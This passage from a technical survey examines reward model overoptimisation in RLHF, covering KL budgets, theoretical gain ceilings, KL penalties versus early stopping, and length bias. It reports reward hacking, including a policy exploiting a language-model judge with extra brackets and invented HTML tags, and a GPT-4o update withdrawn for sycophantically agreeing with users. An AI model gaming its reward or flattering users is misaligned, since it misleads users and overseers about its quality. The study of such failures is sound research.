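Researchers have now seen true quality rise and then fall with best-of-n, PPO, DPO and rubric rewards, and with much newer models than GPT-3. The evidence for the exact formulas is much weaker. Most recent work plots quality against training steps instead of divergence, so it cannot test a formula in √KL. Raychev and colleagues recorded divergence but smoothed some of the values before saving them, and they decline to offer their curve fits as evidence. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples, but they modelled how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data and did not model the shape of the curve.

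The coefficients differ between set-ups, so a developer cannot look up a safe number of nats. To find where true quality peaks for a new model, the developer has to score its checkpoints with something better than the proxy. Using the proxy to score responses to held-out prompts is not enough, because an overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9*.

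Human judges, the obvious alternative to a gold model, can share the proxy's errors. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users said. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version, although expert testers said it felt off. Gao and colleagues had named the gap between what people choose and what they actually want as the main thing their experiment leaves out. The gap can't appear in their experiment because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

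They also warned that their formulas may break down for models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which their own policies were too weak to do.

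## How large a budget can the preference data support?

In theory, the KL budget that a preference dataset can support grows with the logarithm of its size, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues derive this from two upper bounds on the gain in gold reward, one set by the budget K and the other by the number of comparisons M. Beyond the budget at which the two bounds are equal, a larger K can't raise the maximum gain.

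### The ceiling from the budget

The first ceiling applies to any policy, however it came about. Since a KL divergence is never negative, Dymetman's identity for the exponential tilt implies that, for any policy q and any positive number t,

t × E_q[r] ≤ KL(q ‖ π_ref) + log E_{π_ref}[exp(t r)]

Measure r from its average under the reference policy, so that E_q[r] is the gain. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the last term equals t²σ²/2. For a policy within K nats, dividing by t gives

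gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so the lowest value is the one that matters. With K = 2 and σ = 1, the right side is 2.5 at t = 1, 2 at t = 2, and 2.5 again at t = 4. In general, the derivative −K/t² + σ²/2 is zero at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

With σ = 1, 2 nats buy a gain of at most 2, 8 nats at most 4, and 18 nats at most 6.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the exponential tilt reaches this ceiling exactly when rewards are normal. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same ceiling for all sub-Gaussian rewards, whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution allows. A better training algorithm can't beat it. Bounded rewards are sub-Gaussian, and for a reward between 0 and 1 the ceiling is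 √(K/2). This is 0.5 at half a nat and 1 at 2 nats. Beyond that the ceiling is uninformative, because such a reward can't rise by more than 1 anyway.

Before these proofs, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported that reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers explained that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size, but changes the divergence in proportion to its square. They also guessed that the relation might be an upper bound. The reward they measured was the reward model's score. The ceiling applies to both proxy and gold rewards, so it can't explain why the two differ.

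Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to a result in statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that when analysts compute many estimates and report whichever looks best, the expected exaggeration is at most proportional to the square root of the information the choice carries about the noise.

### The ceiling from the data

Aouad and colleagues model the dataset in a simplified setting with a fixed set of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. An annotator compares M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. p represents how well the data generalise from one prompt to another. At p = 1, every comparison helps with every prompt, while at p = 0.01 only about one compared response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt.

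M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM, on average, are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns only the average reward. A policy therefore can't do better than pick the best relevant response in the dataset. Let G be the amount by which that response beats the average, or zero if none does. Then exp(tG) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − average)) over the relevant responses in the dataset. Taking expectations gives

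E[exp(tG)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t × E[G] is at most the logarithm of the left side, so

E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the first bound with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and minimising over t in the same way gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly, so a better way of fitting the reward model can't raise this ceiling. The ceiling also holds when annotators make random mistakes.

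### Where the two ceilings cross

Both ceilings apply, so the gain is at most σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). The two are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). The table assumes p = 0.01.

| Comparisons (M) | Relevant responses in the data (2pM) | Ceilings cross at (nats) | Maximum gain (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
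| 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 |

With 30,000 comparisons, a budget of 4 nats limits the gain to 2.8σ, although the data might support 3.6σ. A budget of 10 nats would allow 4.5σ by itself, but the data still limit the gain to 3.6σ. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like log(pM), ignoring constants.

The crossing point is the divergence at which the policy always chooses the best response. If the reference policy chooses evenly among 600 relevant responses, that divergence is log 600, or 6.4 nats. Diverging further brings no improvement that the data can support.

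The number of comparisons required rises quickly with the size of the gain. At p = 0.01, a gain of 4σ requires at least 149,000 comparisons, and a gain of 5σ requires at least 13 million.

The need for many samples, which limited Ziegler and colleagues' estimates of the tilt, leads to a similar rule without assuming normal rewards. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another takes about e^KL samples in fairly general settings. 600 relevant samples from the reference would be enough to judge policies up to about 6.4 nats away. Beyond that distance the estimates become unreliable, so a policy that looks better may be worse.

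### How precise is the rule?

The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable can be much lower than the second ceiling. Their construction takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. With M = 300,000, this ranks 774 responses, of which about eight are relevant to a given prompt at p = 0.01. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.4σ above the mean, while the ceiling is 4.2σ. Always choosing that response uses about 2 nats of divergence, compared with 8.7 nats at the crossing.

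Aouad and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, which is accurate when p is close to 1 or the dataset is enormous, but not in this example. The theory therefore predicts how the budget should grow with more data, but a developer can't rely on it for a specific number of nats. The developer would also need to know p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure and do not estimate.

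### Testing the law on reward models

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, about a third of them on coding, from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They sampled 600 responses to each prompt from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and paired them off. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs.

They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, enlarging the training set by whole prompts. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, and repeated the experiments with random errors in about a third of the labels.

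In each setting, they fitted a straight line to the peak gains of ten proxies against each of four functions of M. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each function explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
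| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly count against growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and log M fits slightly better when labels are noisy. With the larger proxies and exact labels, √log M fits better in paired tests. The two are hard to tell apart because, over this range of M, a plot of √log M against log M is almost straight, departing from a straight line at the midpoint by only about 4% of its total rise.

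More data also meant more training. Each parameter update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues had found that repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help, which suggests that new data matter more than extra updates. Still, a proxy trained with a single update may perform poorly for reasons unrelated to the amount of information in its data.

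The experiments also go beyond what the proof covers. In the simplified world, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. None of the test prompts appeared in training, so if "response" meant an exact text, the predicted gain would be zero. The theory can apply only if each "response" stands for a kind of response that recurs across prompts, such as a clear explanation or working code. The good fits therefore support √log M as an empirical pattern, but they do not directly test the proof.

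Aouad and colleagues didn't test the rule for setting K either. They fitted the height of each peak, not the divergence at which it occurred. With n = 8,192, best-of-n reaches only 8.0 nats. For the largest dataset, the predicted crossing would fall within that range only if p were below about 0.005.

### Does quality level off or fall past the crossing?

Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that gold reward levels off as the budget grows. In their proof that the predicted gain is achievable, the proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. Responses that nobody compared get an average score, so optimization doesn't favor them. Once the policy always picks the highest-scoring response, a larger budget makes no difference.

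Real reward models can mistakenly give high scores to unfamiliar responses. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation, but the evidence for an actual decline comes from experiments such as those by Gao and colleagues, not from Aouad and colleagues' proof.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, offer a theory that does allow a decline. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε. They compare best-of-n with a good target policy and prove that, up to constant factors, it falls short by at most

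C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

C is larger when the target policy's responses are rarer under the reference. As n grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy badly overrates. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at n = 10,000. The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the second term doubles with every additional 1.4 nats.

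Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall grows at about this rate. In one experiment, on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy rose with n and then fell.

Their bound still leads to a logarithmic rule. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is lowest when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3). If the mean squared error ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple statistical problems, the best n grows like M^(1/3). The best budget then grows like (1/3) log M, so ten times as much data would support about 0.8 more nats instead of 2.3.

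Whether a theory predicts a plateau or a decline depends partly on what it assumes about unfamiliar choices. Aouad and colleagues assume that a response outside the data is worth as much on average as one from the reference policy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a related model of a highly capable agent, in which most possible outcomes are far worse than the starting point. If the agent's reward contains too little information about what its designer wants, optimising it leads to a worse outcome than doing nothing. Language models that move far from the reference policy may be closer to this second model, because responses that a well-trained model almost never gives are often bad.

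### From sampling to training

In their tilting experiments, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 responses they had sampled for each prompt rather than training a policy against their proxies. Reweighting approximates the best policy for a given budget. Reinforcement learning usually gets less reward for the same divergence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this difference on a summarisation task and a safety task. They estimated the highest reward possible at each divergence and compared it with the reward that several methods achieved. At every divergence tested, best-of-n came close to that maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

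Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n, both when improving the gold reward and when overoptimising. They point out that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward. A cap of log(pM) nats could therefore stop reinforcement learning much too early. With 300,000 comparisons, the cap is at most 12.6 nats, reached when p = 1. A budget of 200 nats would need at least e^200 comparisons, far more than anyone could collect.

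The number of comparisons also matters less if developers can choose which responses to compare. The theory assumes that they choose pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, but many teams collect new comparisons from policies they have already improved. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only responses from the initial models. The other was an even mixture of those responses, responses selected by a reward model, and responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the same number of comparisons supported a larger improvement. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection to future work.

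## Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

In the main experiment on this question, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave no more gold reward than stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence. They used one algorithm and mostly default settings. Some later comparisons favour the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge, but few of them compare policies at equal divergence.

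### The reward–KL frontier

Suppose we train two copies of a model on the same proxy reward. We train the first with a KL penalty, and its KL divergence settles at 10 nats. We train the second without a penalty and stop when it reaches 10 nats. If the first copy has the higher gold reward, the penalty has done something that early stopping can't.

Researchers compare the two methods by plotting gold reward against KL divergence. A method's reward–KL frontier is the highest gold reward it reaches at each divergence. A single unpenalised run gives a whole curve, because each checkpoint is a point on it. With a penalty, finding where training settles usually takes a separate run for each value of β.

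If every update reached its optimum, the two copies would be identical, because an unpenalised run would pass through exponential tilts with increasing λ, the same policies that weaker and weaker penalties settle on. Real updates stray from the tilt. By the equation for missed reward, a policy that has strayed earns less proxy reward than the tilt at the same divergence. A penalty could therefore raise the proxy reward at a given divergence by pulling the policy back towards the tilt.

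However, a higher proxy reward does not always mean a higher gold reward. The two policies below are both 0.53 nats from the reference in the example where the proxy overrates response D.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt towards the proxy reward | 0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Policy that favours C | 0.13, 0.30, 0.56, 0.01 | 1.45 | 1.41 |

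The first policy is the best possible by proxy reward, but the second has much more gold reward. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether a penalty improves the gold frontier.

### Same gold reward, more proxy reward

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths. At a given divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward but did not change the gold reward. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off earlier in training, and the gold reward levelled off with it. They described this effect as "akin to early stopping".

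The extra proxy reward did not improve the gold score. It widened the gap between the two scores, which made the proxy a worse guide to quality. The team therefore turned off the KL penalty in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result on KL penalties could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and reports some evidence of this. PPO already keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, which seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, for unknown reasons. The paper's "no penalty" runs were therefore still restrained, and an algorithm with a weaker restraint might benefit more from a penalty.

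A penalised policy and one stopped early can earn the same gold reward and still behave differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that if the penalised policy earns more proxy reward at the same divergence, it must be a different policy. An average gold score could hide differences in how the two generalise to new situations.

### Why KL cannot rank methods

The comparison works because both runs use the same algorithm. KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimisation different methods have done. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n because best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own responses, while PPO keeps changing a policy it has already changed.

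Some of that divergence affects neither reward. Suppose a long response contains 100 places where the reference chooses evenly between two synonyms, and neither reward depends on the choice. If training happens to fix one synonym at every place, the divergence rises by 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats. Now suppose the reference recommends a treatment in half of its responses and advises against it in the other half. If training makes the policy always recommend the treatment, the divergence rises by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the policy now never advises against it.

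The waste comes from the training algorithm rather than from the goal of maximising reward under a KL limit. As Yang and colleagues note, the tilt must do at least as well as best-of-n at the same divergence, by definition, yet best-of-n often beats trained policies in practice. Best-of-n does well because it is already close to the tilt. It multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the rank by reward, and the tilt multiplies it by exp(λr)/Z. The two factors are equal if

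r = b + ((n − 1)/λ) × log u

for some constant b. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case in which they match exactly, assuming that no two responses have the same reward.

For other rewards, best-of-n comes close to the tilt. If rewards are normal, the best of 1,000 responses averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean at a divergence of 5.91 nats, where the ceiling σ√(2K) is 3.44. Yang and colleagues also proved that the per-token divergence between best-of-n and the tilt shrinks to zero as responses get longer, if tokens are independent and the reward adds up over them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

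Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of optimisation, since PPO and best-of-n both maximise it directly. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needs more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaks higher than that of best-of-n. The choice of axis therefore changes which method looks better, and also how the penalty looks, because a penalised run needs more proxy reward than an unpenalised one to reach the same gold reward.

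Researchers still often compare reinforcement learning algorithms at a fixed divergence, looking for the most reward at the lowest KL, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes. A penalty helps them bring runs to similar divergences. But many of the resulting plots of reward against KL use the reward that the policy trained on, so they can't show whether extra reward reflects better responses. For example, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varies the penalty for two algorithms and finds that they lie on nearly the same curve, but it measures reward on held-out prompts with the same reward model used in training.

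### Runs with and without the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the most useful recent ablation, using Qwen 2.5 models and three kinds of reward. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward model was trained on preferences from GPT-4.1-Nano, which also judged the final responses. On the GSM8K math problems, the reward for a correct answer came from either a fixed rule or a small language model that was given the correct answer.

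| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model (win rate) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule (accuracy) | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge (accuracy) | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The AlpacaFarm results are the strongest evidence here that a penalty can do more than early stopping. The researchers stopped runs early both with and without the penalty, based on the win rate during training. If all the runs had followed the same gold frontier, their best checkpoints should have been about equally good, but the penalised ones scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength for each model size, which gave the penalised runs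 more chances to do well, and did not compare the policies at equal divergence.

The largest difference in the table is weaker evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early. With the language-model judge, the unpenalised 1.5B model ended at 1.9% accuracy, down from 37.5% at the start. In the matching runs with the 0.5B model, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. If the larger model followed the same pattern, an early checkpoint might have avoided much of the loss.

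With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors, describes a similar drawback. The researchers added a penalty with β = 0.001 because the model had begun to produce repetitive nonsense, but the reward then stopped rising. Aggressively limiting the size of the gradients kept training stable without stopping the reward from rising.

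The same 2026 ablation study is also evidence against the idea that gold reward depends only on divergence. The researchers plotted gold reward against divergence from the initial model for a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, and the reference resets described earlier beat every fixed penalty strength. Scored by the gold model, the summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Changing how a policy trains can therefore raise the gold reward it reaches at a given divergence, even if changing the strength of an ordinary penalty does not.

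A penalty also seems to work better alongside a better reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a bad reward can move the policy but doesn't improve the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested penalties and combined reward models with errors in 25% of the preference labels. With a single reward model, a penalty of 0.2 was needed to eliminate overoptimisation, and it significantly reduced performance. When the researchers combined several reward models conservatively, by using the lowest score or subtracting a term for disagreement, a penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. Without any penalty, the conservative scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

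### Does the penalty keep training stable?

A KL penalty might also prevent the sudden collapses that end some training runs. Liu and colleagues cite the long reasoning runs in *Scaling Up RL* as evidence that it does, but those runs changed too many things at once to isolate the penalty's effect.

A small KL penalty does not always prevent collapse. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a GRPO run on the Countdown number puzzle with β = 0.001, in which the reward crashed to zero around step 900. The researchers argue that the penalty limits the average divergence but does not stop individual samples from causing very large updates. They tried only this penalty strength with GRPO, but a sufficiently strong penalty did stabilise training on a simpler objective with no clipping or probability ratio.

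*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without its KL term when rewards were rare, but that term measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the data. The models were trained from scratch and had no separate reference. The result is therefore evidence for a trust region, not for a penalty on divergence from the initial model.

A coding choice can even cancel the penalty. Liu and colleagues show that one natural way of writing it has no effect on average. Suppose a program samples responses from the current policy and adds log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) directly to the loss. The reference term doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y|x). That average is

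Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The logged value would correctly estimate the KL divergence, but the term would only add noise to the updates. Multiplying the same log ratio by the gradient of log π(y|x), as PPO's penalty in effect does, gives the correct pull towards the reference.

### Other skills and variety

A KL penalty can be useful even if it doesn't raise gold reward, because the gold score may leave out things developers care about, such as the model's other skills. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger ones partly reduced forgetting of those skills. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after training gave a much better balance between reward and forgetting. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments with verifiable rewards, removing the penalty usually made little difference to forgetting.

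The case that a KL penalty preserves variety is mixed too. In theory, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single best response, but it can't make up for a reference model that rarely gives some of the good responses. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) adds that the usual penalty holds the policy to responses the base model already favours, which restricts exploration. Pan and colleagues found that models trained with a KL-regularised objective still gave less varied responses than their starting models in most settings. They did not test a version without the KL term, which might have lost even more variety.

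### A geometric rule for when to stop

If a KL penalty often does little more than early stopping, developers need a way to decide when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that needs only the proxy reward and an upper bound on how wrong that reward can be.

They represent a policy by its occupancy measure, η, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. When a language model answers one prompt and each whole response is treated as a single action, η is the list of response probabilities. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so any reward function defines a fixed direction of improvement. The possible values of η form a shape with flat sides, because no probability can fall below zero.

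Training first moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along it. After this turn, and after each later one, the new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one.

Suppose the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, and the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy's. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is φ + θ from the step. The true reward is certain to rise only if this total is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Since cos φ is the step's proxy gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of the largest possible gain, the rule is to stop when

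(J(π_{i+1}) − J(π_i)) / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin θ × ‖R‖

Here J is the expected proxy reward, and R is the proxy reward vector restricted to the directions in which policies can move. If θ is 30°, training should stop once the proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum rate.

If the true reward is further from the proxy than θ allows, the rule may not prevent a decline. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as training goes on. If it doesn't, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop training at a worse point than necessary.

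In tests on small decision problems such as grid worlds and randomly generated environments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the early-stopping rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

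The four-response example shows why the loss can be so large. With D overrated, the proxy and gold rewards are 82° apart, so the rule requires the proxy reward to rise at 99% of its maximum rate. The first small step along the tilt achieves only 80%, so the rule would stop training before the first step, although training would have raised the gold reward from 0.60 to 0.88.

The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. Karwowski and colleagues note that estimating η by sampling can take a lot of computation and give noisy results, and the number of possible responses makes both problems much worse. Developers would also need an estimate of θ, and the researchers suggest getting it from the reward model's training data or from expert judgements of true quality.

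## How much of the budget goes on length and style?

Length and style can change a lot with very little divergence, so they can account for most of a policy's gain in reward while using only a small part of its KL budget. Most studies measure how far these features shift or how much reward they bring, but few measure how many nats they use. In simple cases, though, the divergence is easy to calculate.

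### Why length is cheap

Suppose a reference policy has a 1/100 chance of ending its response at every token, whatever it has written so far. Its responses average 100 tokens. Training halves that chance to 1/200 and changes nothing else, so the average doubles to 200 tokens. At each token, the divergence between the two policies is

0.005 × ln(0.005/0.01) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) = −0.00347 + 0.00501 ≈ 0.00155 nats

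By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is the per-token divergence summed over the new policy's responses. These responses average 200 tokens, so doubling the length uses 200 × 0.00155, or about 0.31 nats.

Multiplying the mean length by k uses about k − 1 − ln k nats, almost regardless of the starting length, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 also uses 0.31 nats. Tripling the length uses 0.90 nats, and a tenfold increase uses 6.7.

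This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy with a mean of 200 tokens, because it is the reference exponentially tilted by length. The tilt coefficient λ is ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005 per token. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, a reward of 0.02 for every extra 100 tokens would therefore double the mean length. At slightly more than 0.04 per 100 tokens, the reward for longer responses would always outweigh the penalty, and only a cap on tokens would stop the growth.

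Making responses longer can use more divergence than this in practice. The toy responses vary widely in length, with a standard deviation of about 100 tokens. If lengths instead followed a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, moving the mean to 200 would take 100²/(2 × 30²), or 5.6 nats. Extra tokens also add divergence if training has changed the policy's word choice. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, another 100 tokens add 1 nat.

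The same accounting works for any feature f of a response, such as its length or whether it contains a list:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL( π(f) ‖ π_ref(f) ) + E_f[ KL( π(y|f) ‖ π_ref(y|f) ) ]

The first term is the divergence from changing how often the feature occurs, and the second is the divergence from everything else. If the reference uses a list in 20% of its responses to a prompt and the trained policy uses one in 80%, the first term is 0.83 nats. The divergences for different features can't simply be added, because long answers may also be the ones with lists.

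### The early evidence on length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO and a KL penalty of 0.04 on WebGPT, which has questions with answers compared by people; Stack, which has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations with automatically generated preferences. They then grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared the reward before and after training within each band.

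| Setting | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain at matched length | Share of gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |

Length explained less of the gain on Stack, probably because the responses were already close to the token limit.

These are shares of the reward, not of the KL budget. Singhal and colleagues plotted KL during training but did not divide it between length and other changes. In the toy model, lengthening responses from 100 to 230 tokens would use only 0.47 nats. The increase in length on WebGPT probably used more, because response lengths before and after training barely overlapped. For example, if 95% of the trained policy's responses were longer than a length that only 5% of the original policy's responses exceeded, length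 would account for at least 2.65 nats.

The incentive to write longer answers was certainly strong enough. On WebGPT, the reward rose by roughly 0.6 for every extra 100 tokens, which is about 30 times the slope needed to double the length in the toy model at the same β.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target between 120 and 250 tokens. They also drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, which uses at most 1.2 nats of divergence. Language models acting as annotators compared the results with the starting model's responses.

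| Method | WebGPT win rate | Stack win rate | RLCD win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain this, because on RLCD the longest of eight samples averaged 117 tokens and barely beat the starting model, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 98 tokens and won 64% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to learn to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

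Length still accounted for most of the reward gain under a tighter limit. Tripling the KL penalty cut the mean length on WebGPT from 230 to 120 tokens and the reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20, and length explained 85% of the remaining gain. On RLCD, responses stayed about as long as before, and length's share of the gain rose to 81%. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the reward from improving in two of the three settings.

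Changing the preference data worked better on Stack. The team removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change produced a reward model barely better than chance.

The original data favoured length only slightly. The longer response won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and the comparisons they learned easily were mostly ones the longer response had won. For a reward model trained to prefer harmless responses, the correlation was about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make responses longer.

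### What length corrections change

Rafailov and colleagues measured KL when they added a length penalty to the training of their 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model. The penalty changed the win rate the model achieved at a given KL, but quality still rose and then fell. The model trained with the penalty had higher length-adjusted win rates, but did worse than the one trained without it at small KL budgets. Length was therefore only one of the features that training overoptimised.

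Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well a response's length predicted the log ratio between the trained policy and the reference, whose average is the KL divergence. Length explained more of the variation for smaller models and smaller budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a tight budget relies more on simple features. However, some of the relationship is automatic, because the log ratio is a sum over tokens and longer responses have more terms. The result also describes variation between responses, so it doesn't show how much of the KL divergence is due to length.

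A correction for length bias can look successful and still leave the bias in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method in *Reward Bias Substitution* that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, the correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation among responses to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation is the one that affects them.

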